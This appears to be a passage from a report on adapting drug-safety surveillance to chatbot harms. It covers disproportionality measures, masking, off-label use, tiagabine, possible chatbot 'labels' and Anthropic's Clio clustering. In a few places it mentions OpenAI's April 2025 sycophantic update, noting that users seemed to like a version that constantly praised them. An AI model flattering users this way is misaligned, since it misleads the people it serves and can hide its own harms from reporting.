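| PRR | [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] | Lower 95% limit above 1 and at least 3 reports; or PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.0 (95% interval 2.3 to 3.9); chi-square about 68 |
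| ROR | (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) | Lower 95% limit above 1 and at least 3 (or 5) reports | 3.06 (2.3 to 4.0) |
| IC | log₂[(*a* + ½) ÷ (*E* + ½)], where *E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N* | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.43 (lower limit about 1) |
| EBGM | Geometric mean of the plausible values of λ | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the whole database |

Chi-square measures how far the counts in the table differ from those expected by chance. The voice feature easily passes the PRR, ROR and IC tests. The new feature fails all three, because one report is too few for the PRR and ROR tests and the lower limit of its IC is far below zero.

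A pair that passes is called a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It counts as a signal in the ordinary sense only after someone has read the reports and judged that they suggest a real link. Sometimes reading the reports matters more than the statistics. In 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified sensitivity to light as a possible effect of montelukast, an asthma drug, from 16 reports in eight countries. In four cases the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again. Yet at the end of 2024 VigiBase held only 31 reports of the pair, against 37 expected. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that analysts should never dismiss a signal only because the ratio is unremarkable. A report from someone who gave up a chatbot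 for a month, saw friends again, and lost touch with them after going back to it would be similarly valuable.

### Masking

Now suppose that newspaper stories about people who depend on chatbots prompt 120 readers to report dependence on features other than voice. The voice feature and the reports about it haven't changed, but dependence now appears in 500 of the 38,120 other reports, or 1.3%, so the PRR falls from 3.0 to about 2.3 and the IC from 1.43 to about 1.1. If roughly 190 readers had sent such reports, the PRR would drop below 2 and the pair would fail one of the usual tests. A little over 500 would bring the PRR's lower limit down to 1, and the pair would fail the other test too.

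This effect is called masking. Many reports of an event with one product make the event look ordinary, which hides its link to another product. Masking has delayed the detection of at least one drug effect by years. Venlafaxine, an antidepressant the FDA approved in 1993, can be followed by rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, which are common cholesterol drugs, are an established cause of the same condition and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. When Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues ran the ordinary calculation year by year, venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. When they removed the reports about statins and rhabdomyolysis, venlafaxine stood out from 2003, with 14 reports where 6 were expected.

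How often this happens is less clear. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues removed the product with the strongest masking effect from EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. This revealed 974 further signals of disproportionate reporting, some of which were true. They still concluded that serious masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events with few reports.

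Masking can be severe where it occurs. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (2026) examines the death of bone tissue, for which a few groups of drugs dominate the reports in the FDA's database. As a check, the researchers calculated the ROR for 34 comparison drugs with no expected link to the condition. Without masking, the ratios should have been scattered around 1, but their median was 0.16. Removing the reports about the dominant drugs raised the median only to 0.44.

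A database about chatbots would resemble the bone example more than EudraVigilance as a whole, because it would cover few products and a handful of complaints would probably dominate. Masking would therefore be a routine problem. Analysts can correct for it by removing the suspect reports and recalculating, but they have to know which reports to remove. They can identify statin reports by the drug's name, whereas reports prompted by a newspaper story have no such label, and many of them would be genuine.

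Floods of reports can also create false patterns. Large numbers of unrelated complaints have the opposite effect to masking. If an outage in typed chat brought in 19,000 complaints, the share of other reports naming dependence would fall to 0.67%, raising the PRR for voice to 4.5. Publicity about a product has a more direct effect. Up to 1998, VigiBase contained one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed such a link, it received 42, when 0.4 were expected.

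Reports prompted by lawsuits are easier to spot. VigiBase holds 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in people who took the cancer drug docetaxel, when about 101 would be expected. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues noticed that more than nine in ten of these reports listed the same seven complaints, from hair loss to emotional distress, and that almost no other reports in the database had that combination. They concluded that the reports probably came from a single legal action. After they removed every report with that combination, 67 anhedonia reports remained, when 97 would be expected. Lawyers preparing a case against an AI company could fill a public database in the same way, and so could users campaigning for the return of an old model they were attached to.

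### How well the methods find known drug effects

Screening methods can be judged on sensitivity, the proportion of real reactions that they flag, and positive predictive value, the proportion of their flags that turn out to be real reactions. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, tested both on its own past decisions. Its *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covered 405 medically important reactions that the agency had added to the official information on 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. The researchers applied a simple rule to the reports as they had arrived, flagging any drug-reaction pair with at least three reports and a lower limit on the PRR above 1.

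| Outcome for the 405 reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the usual methods raised them | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged after the usual methods raised them | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The rule found 217 reactions early, by an average of 2.45 years. Finding them would have required someone to assess 1,561 flags, or 7.2 for every reaction found early. The researchers recommended adding the rule to the established methods rather than replacing them.

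These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 405 reactions were all ones that regulators eventually recognised, so the figures leave out any reaction that everybody missed. Predictive value also depends heavily on what analysts test. In *Post-marketing surveillance study on influenza vaccine in South Korea* (2022), a method that scans groups of related events together had a predictive value of 78%, far better than one in seven. But the study's figures for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 63% of the events in its test were real reactions. In routine screening very few pairs are real reactions, so the same method would raise many more false alarms for each true one.

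The choice among the four measures matters less than the thresholds. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), different measures can perform similarly overall if analysts set suitable thresholds. To reduce false alarms, the guideline favors requiring more reports over requiring a higher ratio, which would exclude real reactions whose risk the drug raises only modestly. Some researchers also require different methods to agree. In *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026), a pair had to pass all four tests, which reduces false alarms but must also miss some true signals.

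The agency also advises every organisation to measure performance on the database it will use. Nobody could do this for chatbots yet, because the test needs a list of confirmed effects and AI has no equivalent of the 405 reactions. The people running a new scheme would have to borrow thresholds from medicine and find out over some years how many of their flags were worth following up.

### Why the ratios are not risks

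The table leaves out the millions of people who did not send in reports, so a PRR of 3.0 for the voice feature does not mean that voice users are three times as likely to become dependent.

Suppose 100 million people use the chatbot's other features, so 3.8 per million of them report dependence. If 2 million people use voice, the rate among them is 30 per million, almost eight times as high. If 20 million use voice, the rate is 3 per million, which is lower than for the other features. The PRR is 3.0 in both cases. The PRR can also change when dependence does not. Suppose 1,000 of the voice reports were about poor sound, and the company had fixed the sound before anyone reported it. Dependence would then appear in 60 of the remaining 1,000 voice reports, or 6%, and the PRR would double to 6.0.

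Under-reporting adds to the uncertainty, because people may report dependence on one feature more readily than on another. For these reasons, the READUS-PV guidelines for publishing such studies require authors to state that the analysis alone cannot prove cause or measure how common an event is. They also discourage using it to rank drugs by safety, or treating a low ratio as evidence that a drug is safe or protective. *The REporting of A Disproportionality analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) explains the guidelines point by point.

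The guidelines respond to distortion in published disproportionality studies. The number of these studies rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021, partly because the FDA's data are free to download and the calculations are easy. Almost three-quarters of such studies contained some kind of distortion, such as wording that implied causation. A public database of chatbot complaints would invite similarly distorted studies, probably with more press attention.

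The ratios carry some information about risk. The European guideline notes that they correlate with relative risks from epidemiological studies, although Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as weak and limited to links that were already known. Reviewers can reasonably look at a pair with a ratio of 10 before a pair with a ratio of 1.5, but neither number should appear on a warning label.

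### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

Some of this uncertainty disappears if the analyst knows who uses the product. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users, instead of comparing reports only with other reports. They designed it to find groups that a system harms more than others, such as applicants whom a lending algorithm treats unfairly.

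Suppose that people under 25 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but send 35% of the reports of dependence. They are over-represented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. There are two possible reasons. Young people may come to harm more often, or they may send more reports for each case of harm. The two multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average for all users. An analyst who knows the highest plausible value of relative reporting can calculate a minimum for relative risk. In an example from Dai, Gradu and colleagues, no group over-reports by more than a factor of 1.25, and a test finds that one group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. The group's relative risk is then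 at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members are harmed at least 40% more often than average.

The result depends on the ceiling, which cannot be estimated from the reports themselves. If young people's cases were reported at twice the average rate because their parents were watchful, the floor would fall to 1.75/2, or about 0.9, and the test would no longer show any extra risk.

A second version of the argument concerns the absolute rate of harm and is even more sensitive to assumptions. The analyst has to assume how often harmed and unharmed members of the group report, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate for all users. If these multiples are *T* and *F*, and the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then at least (β − *F*)/(*T* − *F*) of its members have been harmed. With β = 1.5, *T* = 2 and *F* = 1, the minimum is half the group. But when harm is rare, people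 who suffer it may well report at a hundred times the average rate, because most users have nothing to report and so keep the average low. If *T* is 100 and the other values are unchanged, the minimum falls from 50% to about 0.5%.

Reports arrive one at a time, so the researchers used sequential tests, which keep the false-alarm rate bounded even if an analyst checks the results after every report. They also divided the permitted false-alarm rate among all the groups tested, because an analyst who looks at dozens of groups will otherwise find one that seems unusual by chance.

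#### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they had arrived. They used government figures to estimate the share of vaccinated people who belonged to each of 29 groups, defined by age and sex. They tested whether any group had at least 2, 2.5 or 3 times its expected share of reports.

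Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed between 8 May and 6 June, around the time that those under 16 became eligible for the vaccine. Published studies that identified young men as the group most affected came later, so the test might have saved time, although the researchers do not claim that it definitely would have.

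The result is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that an administrator at the time could have picked it out from case studies that doctors published in early 2021. That may be so, but an administrator who started looking in April would not have benefited from an alarm that was theoretically possible in February. Myocarditis is also more common in young men even without the vaccine, so they would be somewhat over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. The test identifies who suffers the event most but does not establish whether the product caused it.

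#### Mortgage refusals

The second, harder trial used American mortgage applications from 2019. Reporters at the news organisation The Markup had already found racial disparities in these data among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have exposed the disparities. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. The data covered about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

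No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. In one version, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with only 10% of those who were struggling financially. In another, every rejected applicant complained. In the third, applicants with healthy finances rarely complained and struggling applicants usually did, which is unlikely but makes a severe test.

The researchers' preferred version of the test treats each report as a small bet that a group is over-represented. With the threshold for over-representation set at 1.2, it first flagged a group after about 400 to 640 reports on average. The flagged groups did face refusals of this kind at 1.65 to 1.7 times the average rate. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to between 4,600 and 16,400. A quicker but less strict test was sometimes wrong. In one setting with the perverse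 pattern of complaints, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

The simulation also shows that a ceiling of 1.25 on over-reporting can be optimistic. The group most inclined to complain sent 1.4 times the average number of reports per case of harm in the mildest pattern, and 2.3 and 2.7 times the average in the other two. With a ceiling of 2.7, over-reporting alone could explain an over-representation of 1.75. The test still mostly pointed to groups that were worse off, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than its formal guarantee suggests.

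If two groups are harmed at the same rate, both kinds of test detect the harm sooner in the larger group. This is a drawback for monitoring emotional reliance, because the people most at risk may be a small group, such as recently bereaved people who live alone. To test for harm in that group, an administrator would also need to know how many of them use the chatbot and which reports came from them.

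### Using these methods for chatbots

A company that holds its chatbot's logs has less need to infer risk from the mix of complaints it receives. It can count the people who used the voice feature last week, search their conversations for signs of dependence, and calculate the share of users who show them. OpenAI's figure for users whose conversations show signs of suicidal intent is a rate of this kind. Such a rate has its own errors, but it does not depend on who chooses to complain.

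The methods are therefore mainly useful to outsiders. A regulator, charity or university that has reports but no access to logs can calculate a PRR immediately. The test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues also requires each group's share of users, which the company knows but may not publish. Surveys could supply rough figures for age and sex, but probably not for narrower groups such as people who use voice after midnight.

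Reports also cover harm that doesn't show up in a conversation. A man may tell a chatbot about his day every evening without mentioning that he has stopped visiting his brother, but his brother can report it. Even the company would learn something from such reports, and might want to screen them for patterns.

Outsiders would have to choose their comparisons carefully. Disproportionality analysis assumes that the rest of the database covers varied products, most of them unconnected with the event. A drug database meets this condition reasonably well, but a chatbot database would contain a few similar products. If all of them fostered dependence equally, the ratio for each would be 1, and the analysis would not flag any of them.

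Measures that use an expected count would also be a problem for the largest product, because the expected count is calculated partly from that product's own reports. If ChatGPT accounted for 80% of all reports, its observed count for dependence could be at most 1.25 times the expected count (1/0.8), even if every report of dependence concerned ChatGPT. That limits the plain IC to 0.32. The PRR has no such limit because it compares the product only with the others, but the comparison would rest on the remaining 20% of reports.

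Comparisons between features of one product look more promising. Voice and typed chat share a maker, a name and much of their publicity, so a general newspaper story about the chatbot should affect reports about both. But people often use several features together, so analysts can link a problem to the wrong one. For example, hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, appears to be linked to cough, with 512 reports against 455 expected. Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause cough, and when reports that mention those drugs are removed, the count is 322 against 331 expected. The voice feature could be wrongly implicated in the same way if its heaviest users also switch on the chatbot's memory for personal details, and the memory is what attracts them. A report form would have to ask about every feature in use, and many people would not know which ones they were using.

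Comparisons between versions can be better still. When a company gives a new version to a random sample of users, they should be similar to the other users in age, loneliness and readiness to complain. If 5% of users have the new version but send 15% of the reports of dependence, differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the excess. But the version itself may change how willing people are to complain. Users in OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update seemed to like the flattering version, and people are unlikely to report a chatbot that constantly praises them, so the most harmful version could produce the fewest reports.

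A more serious limitation for finding unanticipated uses is that all these methods, like trend estimates from incident databases, require the analyst to already have a name for the event. The column headed "names dependence" exists only because someone made dependence a category and coded 440 reports under it. According to the European guideline, automatic screening requires a scheme for classifying events. Doctors had been naming diseases for centuries before anyone computed a PRR, so medicine already had such a scheme. In 2024, an analyst might have coded a report that someone's wife talked to ChatGPT until three in the morning under "excessive use", "sleep", "family conflict" or "other". With similar reports split among these categories, no single category would have collected enough to pass a threshold.

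Even when reports are sorted into categories, the breadth of those categories affects which patterns appear. For tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that can weaken the immune system, VigiBase has 3 reports under the exact term "respiratory tract infection", against 2 expected, which is unremarkable. When related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis are included, there are 109 reports against 83 expected, and the pattern becomes visible. But a broad category can also hide a pattern. Efalizumab, a drug formerly used to treat psoriasis, shows nothing unusual for nerve damage in general, but one specific form, demyelinating polyneuropathy, has 10 reports against 2 expected. For chatbots, "emotional harm" might be too broad to show anything and "grief at the loss of a model" too narrow. The right breadth would become clear only after people had read many reports.

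A coder can also record the reason for using a product as an effect of it. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, and VigiBase has 1,707 reports of that disorder with the drug, when 0.6 would be expected. No drug can give a patient an inherited disease, so the error is obvious. "Loneliness" in a report about a chatbot would be harder to classify, because it could be the reason for using the chatbot or an effect of it. A related problem, confounding by indication, would remain even with better coding.

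Software could help with the first step by grouping reports that mention similar things, without using fixed categories. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues suggest this for drugs, and Dai, Gradu and colleagues hope for tests that generate their own hypotheses as reports come in. Staff could then read a group and name it as a category. They would need to test the category on later reports, since the reports that suggested it are bound to support it.

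A cruder method, which needs no event category, is to watch the total number of reports about each product for sudden rises. The European guideline suggests this for problems that come from a change in how people use a product, particularly new off-label use, because most routine screening looks for links that stay constant over time. Launches, publicity and duplicate reports also cause rises, and according to the guideline there has been little work on how well the method performs. For a chatbot, a jump in reports about one feature would not identify the new use, but it would give staff a reason to read those reports first.

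## What monitoring of off-label drug use offers for AI

Monitoring off-label use could reveal a new use of an AI system before anyone complains about it, whereas disproportionality analysis relies on harms that people have already reported. But off-label monitoring needs a written definition of which uses are approved, and general-purpose chatbots lack one.

### What a drug label fixes

Before selling a drug in the US, a manufacturer must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. The approved label lists warnings and side effects, and specifies the condition, patients, dose and way of taking the drug. A prescription can depart from any of these specifications. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021) gives the examples of a drug tested in adults but prescribed to children, and one tested for eight weeks but prescribed for long-term use.

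Off-label prescribing is legal because the FDA regulates drugs and their makers, while the states regulate doctors. With few exceptions, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug to anyone for any purpose, although its maker may not promote it for unapproved uses.

Many off-label uses are good medicine. Doctors who treat children or pregnant women may have no approved drug to choose. Bodie cites a cancer-care study of 451 uses that a standard reference work accepted for 43 drugs. Of these uses, 56% were off-label, and the researchers judged nine in ten of the off-label uses to be well accepted. A use may stay off-label simply because the manufacturer decides that adding it to the label isn't worth the cost of the trials. Off-label use therefore doesn't by itself indicate harm, but it is a reason to check the evidence.

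Off-label use can also begin quickly. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that it made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a drug's approval.

### How researchers measure off-label use

The most direct method is to compare each prescription with the patient's diagnosis. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, did this for 160 common drugs, using nationally representative American data from 2001. They classified each drug-diagnosis pair as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. A use counted as supported if a drug reference work reported that trials or clinical experience had shown it to be effective.

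The study found that 21% of use was off-label, or about 150 million instances in the year. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support, equal to about 15% of all use. For psychiatric drugs, the share of off-label use with little or no support was 96%, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency.

Other estimates range from 12% to 38% of prescriptions, partly because researchers count off-label use differently. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million prescriptions for 46,770 Americans. About 44% were off-label when they compared the drug's label only with the condition linked to each prescription, but 25% were when they accepted a match with any condition the patient had. If a patient with epilepsy and anxiety takes an epilepsy drug for the anxiety,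 the prescription is off-label under the first rule but not the second.

Researchers who don't know a patient's diagnosis can sometimes detect off-label use from other information, such as the patient's sex. Flutamide is a prostate cancer drug, so any prescription for a woman is off-label. *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions* reports that women accounted for 34.4% of the flutamide billed to the public health service in one Spanish region before an official warning. A chatbot company could similarly watch for conversations that last most of the night as a possible sign of unanticipated use, though people have them for many reasons.

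Drug utilisation studies examine who takes a drug, for what and for how long, and can show whether a use is growing. The lidocaine patch was approved for nerve pain after shingles, but *The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs* found that 82.3% of patients used it for something else. The number of these patients grew by about 15 a month, compared with 3 a month for the approved use.

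In the EU, manufacturers must report off-label cases in which they suspect harm. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on collecting and reporting information on off-label use in pharmacovigilance* (2016), a draft for consultation, they must also promptly tell regulators about off-label use that might change the balance of benefits and risks. The agency expects to require special studies only where the off-label use is already an important safety concern or a recognised gap in knowledge. This approach spares companies from reporting every harmless prescription, but a similar rule for AI would direct attention to uses that somebody already suspects.

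Safety reports can also carry a code for off-label use. In Germany, only 3.5% of 20,854 reports about children and adolescents had this code, according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*. Since doctors often prescribe off-label for children, the code probably misses most cases. A box marked "unusual use" on a chatbot report form would be no more reliable. It would be better for the form to ask what the person was using the chatbot for and let an analyst decide whether anyone had tested that use.

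### Whether off-label use causes more harm

The best-known evidence comes from *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016), which followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The study used an electronic record in which primary care doctors could enter both the reason for a prescription and its outcome. Of the prescriptions, 11.8% were off-label, and about four in five of those lacked strong evidence (Healio, 2015).

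| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment | Adjusted risk compared with approved use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

The extra risk seems to come mainly from uses without strong evidence, so whether anyone has tested a use may matter more than whether it is on the label. The result for well-supported uses is uncertain, because the interval includes a risk up to 38% higher than with approved use. Patients who receive a drug off-label may also differ from other patients in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. For example, approved treatments may already have failed them.

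Later findings are more mixed. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* studied 230 Italian children with epilepsy, psychiatric illness or other neurological disorders, and found that about 13% of prescriptions led to an adverse reaction, whether on-label or off-label. Children taking two or three off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction, but they may also have been sicker.

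Blankart and Lichtenberg found that off-label use was associated with worse health, but they caution that their data cannot show that one caused the other. They also found contraindications, conditions that make a drug too risky for a patient, in 56% of on-label prescriptions and 49% of off-label ones. A drug approved for a condition can therefore be unsuitable for some people who have it. Similarly, a chatbot that has passed tests as a study aid could still be a bad choice for a student who is becoming delusional.

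### Tiagabine and the patients without epilepsy

Tiagabine, which Cephalon sold as Gabitril, came on the market in 1997. The FDA had approved it only for use alongside other epilepsy drugs to treat partial seizures, which start in one part of the brain. Doctors also prescribed it for psychiatric illness, and some patients who had never had epilepsy developed seizures.

In *2005 Safety Alert* (2005), a letter to doctors, Cephalon counted 59 reports of such seizures up to the end of 2004. *Seizure Activity and Off-Label Use of Tiagabine* (Racoosin, Kortepeter and Flowers, 2006) described 31 cases linked to off-label use. The seizures began after an average of three to four months, but sometimes within days of starting the drug or raising the dose. Nobody died, but some patients had continuous seizures without regaining consciousness.

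On 18 February 2005 the FDA announced a new warning on tiagabine's label. According to FDA's *Seizures in Patients Without Epilepsy Being Treated With Gabitril (tiagabine)* (2005), the timing and number of cases strongly suggested that the drug caused the seizures. Some doctors had kept patients on tiagabine after a seizure or raised the dose, presumably because they expected an epilepsy drug to help.

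A count of seizures might not have revealed the problem, because people who take an epilepsy drug often have seizures anyway. The reports were informative because they showed that these patients did not have epilepsy. The strongest argument for asking about purpose on every report form is that these reports showed both the use and the harm. Reports of loneliness among chatbot users are similarly ambiguous, because people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots. If a report described someone who started using a chatbot for tax returns and later stopped seeing friends, existing loneliness would be a less likely explanation.

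The label's dosing advice was also based on studies in which most patients took other epilepsy drugs that speed up the breakdown of tiagabine. Most off-label patients did not take those drugs, and without them the same dose produces about twice the level of tiagabine in the blood. Many of the psychiatric patients were also taking medicines that may make seizures more likely. Chatbot tests could have a similar weakness if the testers have colleagues and friends who would notice a strange idea but the most dependent users have no one who would.

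Cephalon had less reason than the FDA to be surprised by the off-label use of tiagabine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Biopharmaceutical Company, Cephalon, to Pay $425 Million & Enter Plea* (2008), the company allegedly promoted the drug for anxiety, insomnia and pain from 2001 to 2005. It told sales staff to visit psychiatrists and set targets that they could reach only through off-label sales. The settlement covered two other drugs, and Cephalon agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour. A regulator that relies on companies to disclose new uses may learn little about the profitable ones.

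### What could serve as a chatbot's label

Several existing documents serve some of the purposes of a drug label. Emotional support is a good test of each, because people use chatbots for it even though most companies did not set out to provide it.

**Usage policies** mainly list prohibited uses, such as fraud, rather than approved ones. Talking to ChatGPT for comfort doesn't break these rules, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has tested it for that purpose.

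OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It can set out how a model should respond to a lonely user, but it does not record which uses of the model have proved safe.

**System cards** come closer because they report tests of a particular model, but they are organised mostly by danger rather than by use. The GPT-4o card discussed emotional reliance without measuring it, so readers could not tell from it whether an hour of emotional support every evening was safe.

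**The EU's AI Act** defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, promotional material and technical documents. Because this includes advertising, OpenAI's posts about pep talks, life advice and support would be evidence that emotional support had become an intended purpose by August 2025. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use, even innocent use, outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Emotional reliance was foreseeable by August 2024 at the latest, when OpenAI described it. But the duty to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk systems, and emotional support is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Makers of general-purpose models must document the tasks a model is meant to perform, but they need not publish this, and a very general description might be enough.

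**A medical device claim** would give an AI system the closest equivalent to a drug label. In the US, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, so a company can usually avoid that classification by not claiming that its software does either.

### How the FDA has treated mental health chatbots

In November 2025 the FDA met with outside advisers to discuss generative AI for mental health. In its summary for the meeting, the FDA noted that most commercial apps in the field are sold as wellness products and that it had not reviewed them. At the meeting, an FDA official distinguished software that is not a device, low-risk software that the agency chooses not to regulate, and devices that need review before sale.

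The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that offered therapy to people with major depression. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that they were reluctant to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's supervision. The FDA had not approved any generative AI tool for mental health by the following month, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

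In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports medical decisions. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes the changes as relaxing oversight of low-risk products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the changes did not settle how the wellness policy applies to generative AI.

On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The law firm Katten points out that the paper covers only products that already meet the definition of a device and does not change policy. After the paper was published, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

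Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools whatever their makers call them, and that many developers choose words such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid regulation. When a doctor prescribes tiagabine for anxiety, the drug's maker must already monitor its safety because the FDA approved it for epilepsy. ChatGPT has no approved medical use, so its maker has no such duty when people use it for anxiety. A company that openly offered to treat anxiety would face more scrutiny than one whose users sought that treatment from its chatbot uninvited.

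### A list of tested uses

Even a company that intends its AI system for every purpose has tested only certain uses, on certain people, for a certain time. Uses outside those tests can be treated as off-label. The main objection to the comparison with drugs is that a product meant for everything has no off-label use, and this is right if the label is defined by what the company intends. If OpenAI intends ChatGPT to help with whatever people ask, then comforting a widower is as much within its purpose as correcting his spelling. But a company could instead publish a list of the uses it has tested and measure how much use falls outside it.

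The list would need more detail than a set of topics. The entry below is hypothetical.

| Part of a drug label | Equivalent for a chatbot | Entry for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Purpose tested | Comfort after a stressful day |
| Patients | People in the tests | Adults, none in psychiatric care |
| Dose and duration | Amount and length of use tested | Up to 30 minutes a day for four weeks |
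| Contraindications | People for whom the use appears unsafe | People with current delusions |
| Evidence | Tests, results and model version | One experiment, on a version since replaced |

Under this entry, the list does not cover a 15-year-old who seeks comfort from the chatbot or an adult who talks to it for three hours a night. It would also omit many harmless uses, such as writing a wedding speech. A company would not need to forbid these harmless uses, just as a doctor need not avoid every off-label prescription.

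The company would measure the share of use outside the list by sorting conversations by purpose, which software can do without staff reading each one. Three groups would be enough: tested with good results, tested with poor or unclear results, and not tested. The company would then regularly publish each group's share of users and hours as well as messages. OpenAI counted emotional use in about 2% of messages, which would be 20 million out of a billion. If 10 million people sent two each, most were probably asking for occasional support. If 200,000 people sent 100 each, some might have formed a habit that no test had covered.

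The sorting rules would greatly affect the result, as they did for Blankart and Lichtenberg. A company could make the untested share almost disappear by listing "conversation" as a tested use, so an outside body would have to check the list against the tests and independently sort a sample of conversations. The categories should stay the same between periods, or old and new ones should at least overlap for a while, so that a change in the rules is not mistaken for a change in behaviour.

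Test results for one model may also not hold for its successor, and OpenAI has replaced some models within months. Repeating a four-week experiment for each small update would be impractical, but the company could repeat shorter tests and label older results with the version tested. Many chatbots also run on models that another company built. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this is common among generative AI medical devices and that the model makers vary in how much they disclose. A company that sells such a chatbot would have to test its own product, because the model maker's list might not apply to it.

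If OpenAI had kept such a list from May 2024, emotional support would not have been on it, and the company could have watched the share of conversations about emotional support grow during the year before the sycophantic update. But this would have worked only if the sorting had separated personal conversations from other untested uses. It would also have measured only growth in that use, not harm. Eguale and colleagues could compare harm between approved and off-label uses because doctors recorded what happened to their patients. Chat logs often show why someone used a chatbot, but they seldom include what happened to that person afterward.

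## Grouping conversations by use while protecting privacy

To measure untested uses, a company first has to find out what they are. Its staff cannot read millions of private conversations, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses its own models to read them instead. Its system, Clio, shows analysts a description and the size of each group of similar conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

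### How Clio works

Suppose a woman tells Claude at midnight that she has argued with her sister Anna in Leeds and has nobody to talk to. If Clio picks her conversation, it goes through these steps:

1. Clio draws a random sample. Analysts can sample conversations directly, so that each has an equal chance. They can also sample Claude's replies and keep the conversations that contain them, which favours long conversations.
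2. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Anthropic calls the answers "facets". Ordinary code supplies simpler ones, such as the number of turns.
3. The same instructions tell the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details, and to use at most two sentences. The woman's conversation might become "The user wanted comfort after a family argument."
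4. Another program turns this summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
5. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes.
6. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
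7. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the group apart from its neighbours.
8. A model scores each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains no identifying detail). Clio removes groups that score below 3.
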